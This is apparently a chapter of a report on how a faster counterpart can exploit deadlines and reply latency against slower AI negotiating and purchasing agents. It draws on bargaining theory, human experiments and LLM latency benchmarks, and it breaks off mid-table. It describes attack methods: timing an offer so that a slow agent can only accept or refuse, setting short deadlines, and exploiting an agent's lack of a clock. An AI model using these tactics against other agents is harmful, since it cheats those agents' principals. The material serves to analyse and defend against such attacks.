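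Barazandeh and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the example, except that no counterpart was trying to benefit from the deadline. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, simulated laboratory samples to accept or reject. Accepting a good sample earned 1, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting was worth almost nothing. If the answer came late, the software rejected the sample. In one case, the measurements implied a 99.98% chance that the sample was good. The model's fast mode, which answers directly, wrongly rejected it. Its thinking mode accepted it but missed the 2.1-second deadline, so the software rejected the sample.

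Over 600 samples, thinking beat fast answering by 0.123 per decision with a 60-second deadline but by only 0.005 with a 2.1-second one. To find out what the shorter deadline removed, Barazandeh and colleagues timed the answers to 1,200 new decisions under a 60-second limit and worked out which ones a 2.1-second limit would have discarded. In thinking mode, the 45% of answers that would have arrived in time were worth an average of 0.05 more than rejecting, while the late ones were worth 0.25 more. The model could choose how much to reason in this mode, and 96% of the on-time answers involved no thinking.

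So the deadline discarded mainly the answers in which the model had found something to think about. This has a practical consequence for anyone who tests a purchasing agent before trusting it with money. The natural approach is to measure how often it answers in time, measure how good its answers are, and multiply. Here that gives 0.073 per decision, while the model delivered 0.023. The overestimate is

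(share on time) × (share late) × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers),

or 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.2002, which is about 0.050. It shrinks when the comparison stays within groups of similar decisions, though the prediction is still about double the delivered value. A repeat with 300 new decisions again found the late answers more valuable, at 0.206 against 0.066. The data cannot separate the effect of thinking from that of difficulty, because the decisions that take longest may also be the ones where a right answer matters most. For an attacker that distinction hardly matters, since the deadline removes the same answers either way.

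The effect isn't universal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 decided nearly as well without thinking as with it, and Barazandeh and colleagues detected no significant loss from the short deadline. In a further comparison that weighted easy and hard cases equally, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.454 per decision when all its answers counted. When only answers delivered within 2.1 seconds counted, it scored 0.047, compared with 0.284 for Sonnet in its fast mode. A principal who buys the stronger model for its judgment can therefore end up with the worse negotiator if counterparts can set the deadline.

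Barazandeh and colleagues also rescored the recorded answers as if a late reply meant acceptance. Late answers then did far more harm, as expected, since accepting by default can commit the principal to something bad.

### When both sides have to think

So far only the target has been short of time, but Larson and Sandholm study two agents that both face problems too hard to solve before the deadline. They treat each agent's choice of what to think about as part of its strategy. In their example, two delivery companies each have their own trucks and parcels, and each has the individual problem of finding its shortest routes. They could drive fewer miles by pooling trucks and parcels, but planning the pooled routes is a third, joint problem. No known method solves large problems of this type quickly in every case, so each company runs an anytime algorithm and uses the best plan it has when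 time runs out.

The game lasts for T steps. At each step, an agent spends its computing time on its own problem, the other agent's problem or the joint problem, and neither agent can see what the other is doing. At the deadline, one agent makes a single final offer to pay the other x if they both use the proposer's joint plan. If the other agent accepts, it receives x and the proposer keeps the rest of the plan's value. If it refuses, each company uses the plan it made for itself.

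An agent can work on its own problem to improve its outside option, on the joint problem to increase the amount there is to divide, or on the other agent's problem to estimate the least that agent will accept. Time spent on one problem leaves less time for the others.

In *Bargaining with limited computation*, Larson and Sandholm (2001) define a deliberation equilibrium as a pair of strategies, covering both computing and bargaining, in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own. This must hold from every point in the game onwards, given what each agent believes about the other's work so far, and those beliefs must be consistent with the strategies. In *Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents*, they later applied the idea to bidders who have to work out what an item is worth to them.

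#### A known proposer

If both agents know who will make the final offer, the receiver's best strategy is to spend every step on its own problem and accept any offer at least as good as the resulting plan. This strategy is dominant, meaning that it is best whatever the proposer does. The receiver will have the best plan it could have made if the talks fail, and even if they succeed, that plan will have set the minimum offer it would accept.

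The proposer's choice depends on how predictable the computation is. If both agents know the deadline and can foresee exactly how good each plan will be after any number of steps, the proposer spends all its time on either the joint problem or its own. Say that after ten steps the proposer's own plan would be worth 40, the receiver's 30 and the joint plan 90. The proposer works on the joint plan, offers the receiver 30 and keeps 60. With only three steps, the figures might be 35, 25 and 55. Giving the receiver 25 would then leave the proposer 30, less than the 35 from its own plan, so it works alone and there is no deal. A short deadline can therefore prevent an agreement that the agents would have reached under a longer one.

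In this predictable case, the results still hold if the agents have different performance profiles, as long as both know them, so the theory covers a fast agent facing a slow one. Suppose the proposer is so fast that its joint plan is already worth 90 after three steps, when the receiver's own plan is worth 25. Under a three-step deadline, the proposer offers 25 and keeps 65. A ten-step deadline would give the receiver time to improve its own plan to 30, and the proposer would have to offer that much. The shorter deadline therefore transfers 5 from the receiver to the proposer. If the two agents were equally slow, both would lose from it. A shorter deadline benefits the proposer only if the proposer's own work is nearly done.

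When the quality of future plans is uncertain, each agent uses a performance profile tree. Each branch is a possible sequence of results, with a probability taken from earlier runs on similar problems. An agent can therefore revise its forecast as its own results come in. The receiver's strategy stays the same. The proposer may now want to spend time on the receiver's problem to judge how low an offer the receiver might accept, and it may switch between problems several times. Larson and Sandholm give an algorithm that finds the best plan of work by working backwards from the deadline, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

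#### Unknown deadlines and unknown proposers

An agent that doesn't know the deadline can still plan using the probability of each possible stopping time. If the deadline is equally likely to fall after the first, second or third step, there is a one in three chance that it falls after the first. If it doesn't, there is a one in two chance that it falls after the second. The proposer has to plan for being stopped at each point, so it may secure a decent plan of its own before turning to the joint problem. If it knew the deadline, it could concentrate on one of the two. The receiver has nothing to replan, so in this theory the proposer gains little by hiding the deadline from it, though doing so would hurt a receiver whose program needs to know its stopping time.

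If neither agent knows who will propose, there may be no pure equilibrium, meaning no pair of fixed strategies that both would stick to. Larson and Sandholm's example has two steps, but a one-step version shows the difficulty. A coin toss at the deadline picks the proposer. One step on the joint problem gives a plan worth 100. One step on its own problem gives agent A a plan worth 10 and agent B a plan worth 60. An agent has no plan for a problem it skipped.

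If both work on the joint problem, neither has a fallback, so each would offer the other nothing, and B can expect 50. B does better to secure its own 60. But if A expects B to do that, A will offer 60 whenever it proposes. A cannot see what B has computed, so B could work on the joint plan instead, still collect that offer, and average 80. If A expects this, it goes back to offering nothing, and B again does better to secure its 60. The other combinations are unstable too, because A always gains by moving from its own problem to the joint one.

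In the only equilibrium, both agents choose their strategies at random. A works on the joint plan and offers B 60 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, while B works on its own plan 60% of the time. On average A gets 20 and B gets 60, for a total of 80 out of a possible 100. The other 20 is lost when B has no joint plan to propose, or when A offers nothing and B has a good plan of its own. Both would prefer always to use the joint plan, with A getting 30 and B getting 70, but neither can prove what it has been computing. In their 2001 article, Larson and Sandholm report such cases, where the only equilibrium outcome is not Pareto efficient, meaning that some other outcome would benefit at least one agent and harm neither.

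#### Offers along the way

Real negotiators usually exchange several offers. *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* (Larson and Sandholm, 2002) lets the two agents take turns proposing after every step. This makes the number of possible strategies enormous but hardly changes the result. Neither agent makes a serious offer before the deadline, and whoever has the last turn makes the final offer, as in the simpler game.

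Agents hold back early offers because an offer reveals something about which plans the proposer has and how good they are. If the other side accepts at once, the proposer has to conclude that it offered too much. The same reasoning applies to any lower offer, until no early offer is worth making. The exception is when every plan stops improving before the deadline. The agents then have nothing to wait for and may agree early.

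The two sides may also have different deadlines. If both deadlines are known, the talks end at the earlier one, but the agent with more time can keep improving its own plan afterwards, which strengthens its outside option. Larson and Sandholm find that this agent doesn't always have the advantage, because it also matters which agent has the right to make the offer at the earlier deadline. If each agent knows only the probabilities of the other's possible deadlines, both still wait until the first deadline arrives.

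In this theory, even two honest agents would stay quiet until the last moment, when one of them would make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

### Where present agents depart from the theory

In these models, the receiver can see immediately what x is worth because x is an amount of money. Under the theory, a hurried buyer should therefore spend its time on the outside option. For the valve quote, that means asking the usual supplier for a price before doing anything else. When the offer is a contract with a penalty clause on page nine, the target has to divide its time between the contract and the alternatives, and Larson and Sandholm's dominant strategy no longer applies.

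Their results also require both agents to know the performance profiles and to know that the other knows them. They argue that this is roughly true of companies that have solved the same kind of problem for years with similar published algorithms. It is much less true of a language-model agent reading an unfamiliar contract, because its developer may have no record of how its accuracy on such contracts changes with time. The attacker, who writes similar contracts every day and can test them on the same model, could easily know more about the target's profile than the target's principal does.

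Another assumption is that more computing never makes a plan worse. This holds for an algorithm that keeps the best route it has found so far, but not always for a language model. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) associates extended reasoning with models abandoning correct answers. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes tests that kept models reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever they tried to stop. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the minimum reasoning length for any model or dataset. On logic puzzles in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved with longer reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 showed no steady trend.

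Other profiles are flat. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort on factual questions, with almost no change in accuracy. The models in that paper are older, but Barazandeh and colleagues saw something similar with Haiku 5.5 in late 2026. When time didn't count, low-effort thinking cut the model's losses from wrong decisions by 79%, and medium and high effort brought no further gain that they could detect. A deadline that removes only the later part of the reasoning doesn't harm the target if the profile is flat there, and helps it if the profile falls. An attacker that assumes a steadily rising curve will sometimes hurry a target for no benefit.

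The theory also assumes that agents divide their computing time perfectly. The title of *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) states that reasoning models "fail to ration" theirs across questions, and *MetaCtrl* (2026) explains overthinking as a failure to keep checking whether more computation is worthwhile, as Russell and Wefald's rule requires. A target with this fault may spend its 20 seconds on a trivial clause and have none left for the price. The deadline would then harm it more than the theory predicts.

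Finally, a language model may not give its best answer so far when it is stopped, as an anytime algorithm does. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that on hard mathematics and programming tasks, models cut off early often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its normal length. Some models that were told to hurry stopped reasoning almost at once, although they had room to continue. Reasoning inside the answer can make the reply late, while stopping too soon leaves available time unused. Either way, the target does worse than its performance profile would predict for the time it had.

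## Who concedes when bargaining time runs out

In Larson and Sandholm's bargaining game, both agents wait until the deadline, and whoever has the last turn makes the only offer that counts. That turn is valuable even when both agents think instantly, for reasons economists explained long before negotiating software was common. Their reasoning also shows how a difference in latency can decide which agent makes the final offer.

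### What the last offer is worth

In 1972 the economist Ingolf Ståhl analysed bargaining with a fixed number of turns. Suppose agents A and B have 100 to divide. They take turns proposing a split, which the other agent accepts or refuses. Each refusal shrinks the amount by 10% to reflect the harm of delay. If the last proposal is refused, both get nothing.

Economists solve this game by backward induction, which means starting from the last turn. With two turns, A proposes first and B second. If they reach the second turn, 90 remains, and A will accept even a tiny share because refusing would leave it with nothing. B can therefore keep about 90. B will refuse anything less than that in the first turn, so A does best by offering B 90 and keeping 10.

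If there is a third turn, A makes the last offer. By then 81 would remain, and A could keep all of it. In the second turn, B would therefore have to offer A 81 and keep 9. So in the first turn A offers B only 9 and keeps 91, compared with 10 when there are only two turns.

In this theory the agents foresee what would happen on the last turn and agree at once. If delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal, the agent who would propose last gets practically everything, however many turns there are. A deal hardly loses value between messages in a one-minute negotiation, so software agents are closer to this extreme case.

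Without a deadline, most of the advantage disappears. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, which Wittbrodt (2025) summarises in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, the agents can take turns proposing forever, but they again agree immediately. If the first proposer can expect x, the other agent can expect 0.9x by refusing and becoming the proposer, so x + 0.9x = 100. The first proposer gets about 52.6 and the other agent gets about 47.4.

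Making the last offer lets a side claim at most the full gain from the deal. If the valves in the earlier example cost the supplier $8.50 each to make, that gain is 80 cents per valve, the difference between the cost and the buyer's reservation value of $9.30. A supplier making the last offer can ask for $9.30, but only a buyer that is still working out what the quote is worth would pay $9.60.

### When each side hides its deadline

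In Ståhl's model, both agents know when the game ends. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) study software agents that each have a firm deadline the other doesn't know. Either agent can make or accept an offer at any moment. Sandholm and Vulkan prove that the only equilibrium outcome is for both agents to wait until the first deadline, when the agent facing it concedes everything.

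An agent gives in at its deadline because it has nothing to gain by holding out. More surprisingly, the two agents never compromise earlier. Suppose each deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next 100 seconds. An agent whose deadline is at 80 seconds has an 80% chance of outlasting the other and taking everything. It can therefore expect 80% of the total on average by waiting, so it has no reason to settle for half. Only an agent with less than 50 seconds would offer an even split.

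A recipient that sees the offer can infer that the sender has less than 50 seconds. A recipient with 40 seconds therefore has an 80% chance of outlasting the sender, and refuses. Only a recipient with less than 25 seconds would accept. But the offer is then unattractive to most of the agents that were going to send it, because they could probably outlast any recipient that would accept. Now only a sender with less than 12.5 seconds would make the offer, and the limit keeps halving until nobody makes it or accepts it. Uneven splits unravel in the same way.

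This also explains why caution does not help. Suppose both agents dislike risk so much that they would accept a guaranteed half in place of a 70% chance of everything. The limits then fall more slowly, from 70 seconds to 49 to 34, but still end at zero. Sandholm and Vulkan find that in most cases an agent's payoff does not depend on its attitude to risk or on how much it prefers to get its share early.

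They also present a protocol that produces the same outcome in dominant strategies. Under one such rule, both agents report their deadlines, and when the earlier reported deadline arrives, the agent that reported the later one gets everything. An agent gains nothing by reporting a deadline later than its true one, because if the exaggeration changes who wins, the payment comes after the agent's true deadline, when it is worthless. Reporting an earlier deadline can only turn a win into a loss. The rule saves both sides the work of bluffing, but a target with little time would be unlikely to agree to it.

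Sandholm and Vulkan's agents can concede instantly. But an agent that takes 20 seconds to reply has to start conceding 20 seconds before its deadline, so it gives in before an otherwise identical opponent that replies in 2 seconds.

Some negotiating software concedes on a schedule. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2004), in *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation*, model software buyers and sellers that alternate offers, each with its own deadline. The buyer's price at time t is

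starting price + φ(t) × (reservation price − starting price),

where φ(t) reaches 1 at the buyer's deadline. If φ rises steadily over 60 seconds, a valve buyer that starts at $8.30 offers $8.80 after 30 seconds and $9.30 at the end. A "Boulware" buyer stays near its starting price until late, and a "Conceder" moves early, but both finish at the reservation price. Fatima and colleagues assume that any agreement within an agent's limits is better than none, so it is best for the agent to offer its reservation price by its deadline at the latest. A supplier that knows the deadline can simply wait for $9.30.

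### Sixty seconds to split 100

Suppose an attacker and a target have 60 seconds to split 100, and both get nothing if they fail. Messages arrive instantly. The attacker needs 2 seconds to accept or counter an offer, and the target needs 20.

If the attacker's offer arrives with 21 seconds left, the target's answer arrives with 1 second left. The target can still accept, but a counter-offer would be useless because the attacker needs 2 seconds to accept it. The attacker can therefore turn an ordinary offer into an ultimatum by choosing when to send it.

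The attacker has to time the offer precisely. If it arrives with 23 seconds left, the target can send a counter-offer that arrives with 3 seconds left, and the attacker can then only accept or refuse. If it arrives with 19 seconds left, the target cannot accept in time.

| Time left when the offer arrives | Attacker's offer to the target | Target's offer to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| More than 22 s | Target can still make a useful counter-offer | Attacker can still make a useful counter-offer |
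| 20 to 22 s | Target can only accept or refuse | Attacker can only accept or refuse |
| 2 to 20 s | Too late for the target to accept | Attacker can only accept or refuse |
| Less than 2 s | Too late for the target to accept | Too late for the attacker to accept |

The right-hand column shows that the slower agent does not have to lose. The attacker has only a 2-second window to deliver an ultimatum, while the target has 20 seconds. With 5 seconds left, the attacker could write a counter-offer, but the target would be too slow to consider it, so the target's last offer is final.

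To use this advantage, the target needs an offer ready. It can start preparing one when the talks open, or earlier, and hold it until 5 seconds remain. If the two must take turns, the order matters more than speed. The theory predicts that the target gets nearly everything if it goes first, but an attacker that goes first can hold its own offer until 21 seconds remain and get nearly everything itself.

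If either side can write at any time, both can make a last-minute offer. Suppose the attacker's offer arrives with 21 seconds left and the target's with 5. Each side then has to decide whether to accept the other's offer without knowing what the other will do, and if both hold out, there is no deal. If the target's software discards any offer that arrives in the last 22 seconds, the attacker has to accept the target's offer to get a deal, but this gives it a reason to concede only if it knows about the rule.

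The business school INSEAD gives human negotiators similar advice about timing. INSEAD Knowledge's *delay your offer not your deadline* describes models in which two parties keep looking for alternatives while they consider a deal with each other. The longer an offer stays open, the more time the counterpart has to search, so a party that wants to limit that search does better to make its offer later than to keep it open longer.

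A slow agent has two disadvantages that the table leaves out. First, it needs to know how much time is left, and a language model without a clock doesn't know. Second, the attacker often sets the deadline. An attacker that can send an offer at any moment and announce that it expires in 21 seconds no longer has to hit a 2-second window. In *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, Ozyurt (2015) finds that the option to set a deadline gives a negotiator more bargaining power. In that model, rational negotiators can make their threats credible by imitating obstinate ones, who always carry theirs out.

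Even so, the ability to issue ultimatums can harm the side that has it. In *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021), some players have a justified claim, never concede, and issue an ultimatum whenever they can. Others have no such claim but can bluff. When a player who could have issued an ultimatum stays silent, the other side has more reason to suspect a bluff. The paper shows that the opportunity to issue ultimatums can slow or speed up the growth of a player's reputation for firmness.

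#### When messages arrive late

Real messages take time to arrive. If the delay varies randomly between 0 and 4 seconds, an attacker aiming for its 2-second window will hit it at most half the time. If the message arrives early, the target gets the last word, and if it arrives late, there is no deal. The target can always hit its own 20-second window by aiming for the middle.

Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, study two players who face the same random delays. The players wait at first, then make and reject offers. Any agreement comes late, and sometimes they miss the deadline. On average they divide the gain almost evenly, because neither can be sure of making the last offer. A language model's reply time also varies from one message to the next, which should protect a target somewhat but also cause some deals to be lost. The protection is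 weaker when the attacker's timing is reliable.

### Private values and forgotten deadlines

A proposer that makes the final offer may still not know how much it can ask for. William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2013) study a seller that makes repeated offers to a buyer before a deadline, without knowing how much the buyer values the good. Some sales happen gradually as the price falls, followed by a burst at the deadline.

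Suppose the seller has no costs, and the buyers left at the last moment value the item at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 60. The seller's best final price is 30, and half of those buyers accept it at once, which produces the burst of deals at the deadline. Both sides concede something, since the seller drops its price and buyers who had been hoping for a lower one give up waiting. Fuchs and Skrzypacz also find that when failure to agree has worse consequences, more deals happen, and a larger share of them happen at the very end.

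Backward induction also fails if the responder does not know it is in the last round. Wittbrodt models a responder that cannot tell one round from another and remembers nothing of earlier rounds, like a firm whose negotiators keep changing. In each round the proposer asks for either 75 or 50 out of 100. A responder that knew which round it was in would accept 25 in the last round, and therefore in every earlier one.

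The forgetful responder may do the same. But in another equilibrium, it refuses 25 and the proposer always offers an even split. In a third, the responder accepts 25 two-thirds of the time, whatever the round. The proposer can then expect 50 from a greedy offer in the last round (two-thirds of 75), the same as from an even split, so it sometimes offers the even split. The responder rejects the first offer a third of the time.

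The responder gains little from this third equilibrium. With two rounds and no loss from delay, the proposer makes a greedy offer in the last round 60% of the time. On average, the responder gets 26.7 instead of 25, and the proposer gets 66.7 instead of 75. The responder gains only a small part of what the proposer loses because one negotiation in 15 ends without a deal.

An agent with no sense of time could benefit in this way only if its counterpart knew about the weakness and expected the agent to refuse offers. An attacker that has seen the agent accept late offers has no reason to make them generous.

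### What people do near a deadline

People often leave agreements to the end. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a 1983 study by Williams in which 70% of a sample of civil court cases settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. It also cites laboratory work by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), in which the details of the bargaining affected the terms of agreements much more than they affected how heavily agreements clustered near the deadline.

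Gneezy and colleagues tested whether the last mover takes almost everything. In their game, a proposer offers part of 25 tokens to a responder. If the responder refuses, the proposer must either raise the offer by at least one token or end the game with nothing for either side. In theory, a responder who cares only about money should keep refusing until the offer reaches 24 when there is no deadline, because the proposer will always prefer a little to nothing. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer 1, so the responder's predicted share falls to 1 token.

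Over 25 games, the average accepted offer was 13.34 tokens with no deadline, 11.48 with a three-minute deadline and 10.52 with a one-minute deadline. The deadlines lowered the average by less than 3 tokens, in the predicted direction but far short of the predicted 23. The tokens were worth only 5 cents each, and people in such games often refuse splits they consider unfair.

The deadline had a larger effect in another version of the game, where the proposer could abandon one responder and turn to a second. The average accepted offer was 10.60 tokens without a deadline and 8.45 with a three-minute deadline. In the last five games, when the players had experience, the average with the deadline fell to 7.07. A supplier's agent with several customers waiting is in a similar position to the proposer.

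Other evidence suggests that a tight deadline does more to prevent deals than to change their terms. In an experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students bargained in pairs by online chat over a salary budget. In each pair, the student who had done better in a quiz could point to an earlier two-thirds share, while the other could argue for half.

| | 10 minutes | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
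| Pairs that failed to agree | 4.5% | 31.4% |
| Higher scorer's average share when they agreed | 59% | 60% |
| Agreements reached in the last 5 seconds | 31% | 50% |
| Average number of proposals per pair | 11.5 | 5.2 |

With 45 seconds, 38% of pairs failed to reach a deal. Even with 90 seconds, the students had time to exchange several proposals, so slow typing alone does not explain the failures. If a failed deal counts as zero, the higher scorer averaged about 56% of the budget with 10 minutes and 41% with 90 seconds. The lower scorer's average fell from 39% to 27%. Both students had the same time limit and neither was slower by design, so the experiment shows the damage a deadline does when neither side is positioned to exploit it.

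In contrast, an older review of many experiments, *THE IMPACT OF TIME PRESSURE IN NEGOTIATION* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998), finds that high time pressure makes people concede more and makes agreement more likely. The two results may be compatible, because the review also reports weaker effects on people's strategies when the opponent was inflexible or the negotiation was complex, and the Bilkent students each had a principle to defend. At Bilkent, time pressure also seemed to cause more failures among pairs whose first proposals were far apart. A hurried negotiator may concede readily over a simple price but get stuck when each side thinks it has the better claim.

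Slowness does not always hurt a negotiator who faces a human, as the theory suggests it should. Duke Fuqua's *When Waiting Pays* reports three studies of bargaining over everyday goods such as mugs and USB drives. Unexpected delays made buyers more likely to buy, and a delay of 90 seconds sometimes raised the price they paid. One of the researchers suggests that people become more attached to a purchase after putting time and effort into it. A slow selling agent might therefore do well against people, but there is no obvious reason why waiting would make a software buyer value a mug more.

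### Whether to disclose a deadline

Experiments with people suggest that it can be a mistake for negotiators to hide that they are short of time, as they usually try to do. Moore (2004) is titled *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*. A later experiment, *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, varied the time pressure, who knew about it, and the quality of each side's outside option. Negotiators did better when they revealed their deadlines, even if their outside option was poor. Sandholm and Vulkan's result, by contrast, seems to support hiding a deadline, since an offer in their model fails precisely because it suggests an early one.

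There is reason for caution about the later finding, which Francesca Gino and Don Moore published in 2008. In *Living #140*, a 2024 note on the paper's data, Moore states that Gino ran the study and collected and analysed the data. Harvard has since revoked Gino's tenure after finding research misconduct in other studies; she denies the misconduct. The data for the 2008 study are public, and Moore reports no problem with them in his note.

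Disclosure might work for a reason that doesn't depend on those data. Esade's *Tik tok tactics* explains that a final deadline hurts everyone involved if it passes without a deal. If a buyer must leave in ten minutes, the seller also has only ten minutes to sell to that buyer. A seller who doesn't know this may haggle as if there were an hour left and lose the sale. Once the buyer reveals the deadline and the seller believes it, both know when the talks will end.

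Disclosure replaces Sandholm and Vulkan's game with something closer to Ståhl's, in which whoever makes the last offer has the advantage. That can help a slow agent with an offer ready to send, but it can also help an attacker, which now knows exactly when 21 seconds will remain. Human negotiators rarely face an opponent that can time a message to the second, so the experiments on disclosure provide little evidence about this risk. An attacker needs to know both the deadline and the agent's latency to time an ultimatum, so an agent could tell a stalling counterpart that it must finish within ten minutes but keep its latency secret.

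## Where speed gaps come from and how an attacker can widen them

In the 60-second negotiation, the attacker needed 2 seconds to reply and the target needed 20. Long reasoning alone can cause a gap that wide, but several other things affect latency.

An agent's latency is roughly

time to read the messages + (reasoning tokens + reply tokens) × time per token + tool calls + human approval.

The time a model takes per token depends heavily on its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how long several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, took to make short decisions. With parameters stored in 8 bits each, the 1.5-billion-parameter version took 142 milliseconds and the 14-billion-parameter version took 801. With 16 bits, which is more precise, the larger model took 1,302 milliseconds.

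An agent's speed also depends on how many users share a chip. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) ran a model with 1.7 billion parameters on Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip. A lone user got a token every 2.15 milliseconds, but when sixteen users shared the chip, each got one every 6.35 milliseconds. Sharing cut the energy per token by about two-thirds, so a provider saves money by putting more users on each chip. It therefore has a reason to charge more for a fast tier, which would let the richer side of a negotiation buy lower latency from the same model.

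Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, a company designing a chip that can run only one model architecture. They estimate that the chip would produce a token every 0.05 milliseconds for each of twelve users, 110 times as fast as Nvidia's B300. An agent's average reasoning turn would take 57 milliseconds instead of 2.46 seconds. Nobody has made the chip yet, and Exstill ran the Nvidia tests itself. The company concedes that better-tuned software would cut its advantage by about half.

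Here is what those speeds would mean for the purchasing agent in the valve example, with its 3,000 reasoning tokens, 200-token reply and 15 seconds of enquiries:

| Hardware | Time per token | Reasoning and reply | Total latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 ms | 32 s | 47 s |
| B300 shared by sixteen users | 6.35 ms | 20.3 s | 35.3 s |
| B300 with one user | 2.15 ms | 6.9 s | 21.9 s |
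| Exstill's design (estimate) | 0.05 ms | 0.2 s | 15.2 s |

Only the unbuilt chip meets the supplier's 20-second deadline. The last three rows also assume a very small model, which may not be good enough to judge a supply contract. Fast chips could help larger models by running a small model that drafts the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. In Exstill's simulations, the gain was up to 6.6 times for a single user.

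With Exstill's design, the agent would spend nearly all of the 15.2 seconds on the enquiries, which a faster chip doesn't shorten. Some of that time may be spent waiting for the attacker's own website, if the agent has to fetch the price list or the terms from there. If a manager takes five minutes to approve each order, a faster chip makes almost no difference.

### Better deals without a clock

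A stronger model can get better terms even when nobody is in a hurry. This advantage is easy to confuse with a speed advantage, because the attacker may have both.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another over electronics, vehicles and property. Buyer and seller were both told the retail price. The buyer was also told its budget, and the seller was told an estimate of the wholesale cost. They could exchange messages for up to 30 rounds, with no time limit.

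Zhu and colleagues measured what a weak agent costs its principal, using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models as the weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. Against a strong seller, weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did. Against a strong buyer, weak sellers received 7% to 14% less than a strong seller did. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect the property deals. The gap is wider when discounts are measured as a share of the retail price. The strong buyer got 6% off from the strong seller and 11% to 17% off from the weak ones.

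Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) made a similar comparison with real goods. Sixty-nine Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents traded for them in an office marketplace without consulting them again. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or by the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

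For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These gaps are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference.

The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as the others rated theirs, and of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. The company was testing its own models on its own staff, but the finding is still worrying, because a principal who can't tell that an agent bargained badly with plenty of time is unlikely to notice that a deadline made it bargain worse.

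Haiku's size may make it faster, but speed gave it no advantage here because the marketplace software chose at random which agent acted next.

Part of a strong model's advantage comes from reasoning, which takes time. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues tested models with reasoning on and off in three negotiation games. They scored each model from 0 to 100, based on how often it completed a game within the rules and how good the outcome was. With reasoning, GPT-5's average score rose from 61.1 to 92.5, and its cost almost quadrupled. Claude 4's average rose from 62.6 to 86.6. A version of Llama trained on another model's reasoning scored only 15.1, compared with 35.7 for the ordinary version.

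These scores give a rough idea of how much worse a model would do if a deadline left it no time to reason, and the difference varies widely between models. In the English version of a game about dividing a set of items, GPT-5 scored 87.9 with reasoning and 32.3 without, while Claude 4 scored 94.4 and 90.1. An attacker would gain far more by hurrying GPT-5 than Claude 4. But both players in each game were copies of the same model, and the games partly reward cooperation, so the results don't show how a model that reasons would fare against one that doesn't. Hakimov and colleagues also measured cost in money and tokens, not seconds.

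### When speed counts

The model that bargains best without a time limit may reply too late when there is a deadline. Several contests have penalized models for responding slowly.

Kang and colleagues built HFTBench, a simulation of share trading, where firms already compete on speed. It replays Nvidia and Amazon share prices from one day in August 2024. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 2%, each agent decides whether to trade. All agents see the same information, but those that answer sooner get better prices. The researchers varied the models' size and precision, including mixtures in which some layers used only 4 bits.

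| Model | Precision | Latency | Return over the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 16-bit | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| 14 billion | 8-bit | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 8-bit, with 20% of layers at 4-bit | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 14 billion | 8-bit, with 40% of layers at 4-bit | 623 ms | 12.9% |
| 7 billion | 16-bit | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8-bit | 394 ms | −12.9% |

Up to a point, the large model earned more by answering faster with slightly worse judgement. Beyond that point its returns fell, and with 60% of layers at 4 bits it earned nothing. The smaller model was faster still but lost money, and speeding it up increased the loss. A single day's trading in two shares is a small sample, and the simulation rewards speed by design. Still, the pattern is what the earlier theory of deliberation would predict, since a fast answer is only worth having if it is right often enough.

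Kang and colleagues also had models play the fighting game Street Fighter, where they expected speed to matter more. A 3-billion-parameter model compressed to 8 bits had a latency of 222 milliseconds and beat its 16-bit version in 72.5% of matches. With 30% of its layers at 4 bits, its latency fell to 200 milliseconds and it won 80%. Further compression cut latency to 178 milliseconds but made the model play so badly that it won only 12.5%. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds gives no advantage.

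The clearest reversal comes from a war game. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, gave two models identical armies on a map of hexagons, with each side unable to see all of the other's units. In one version the models took turns and could think for as long as they liked. In the other, the game went on while they were thinking. The table shows how often some of the models won:

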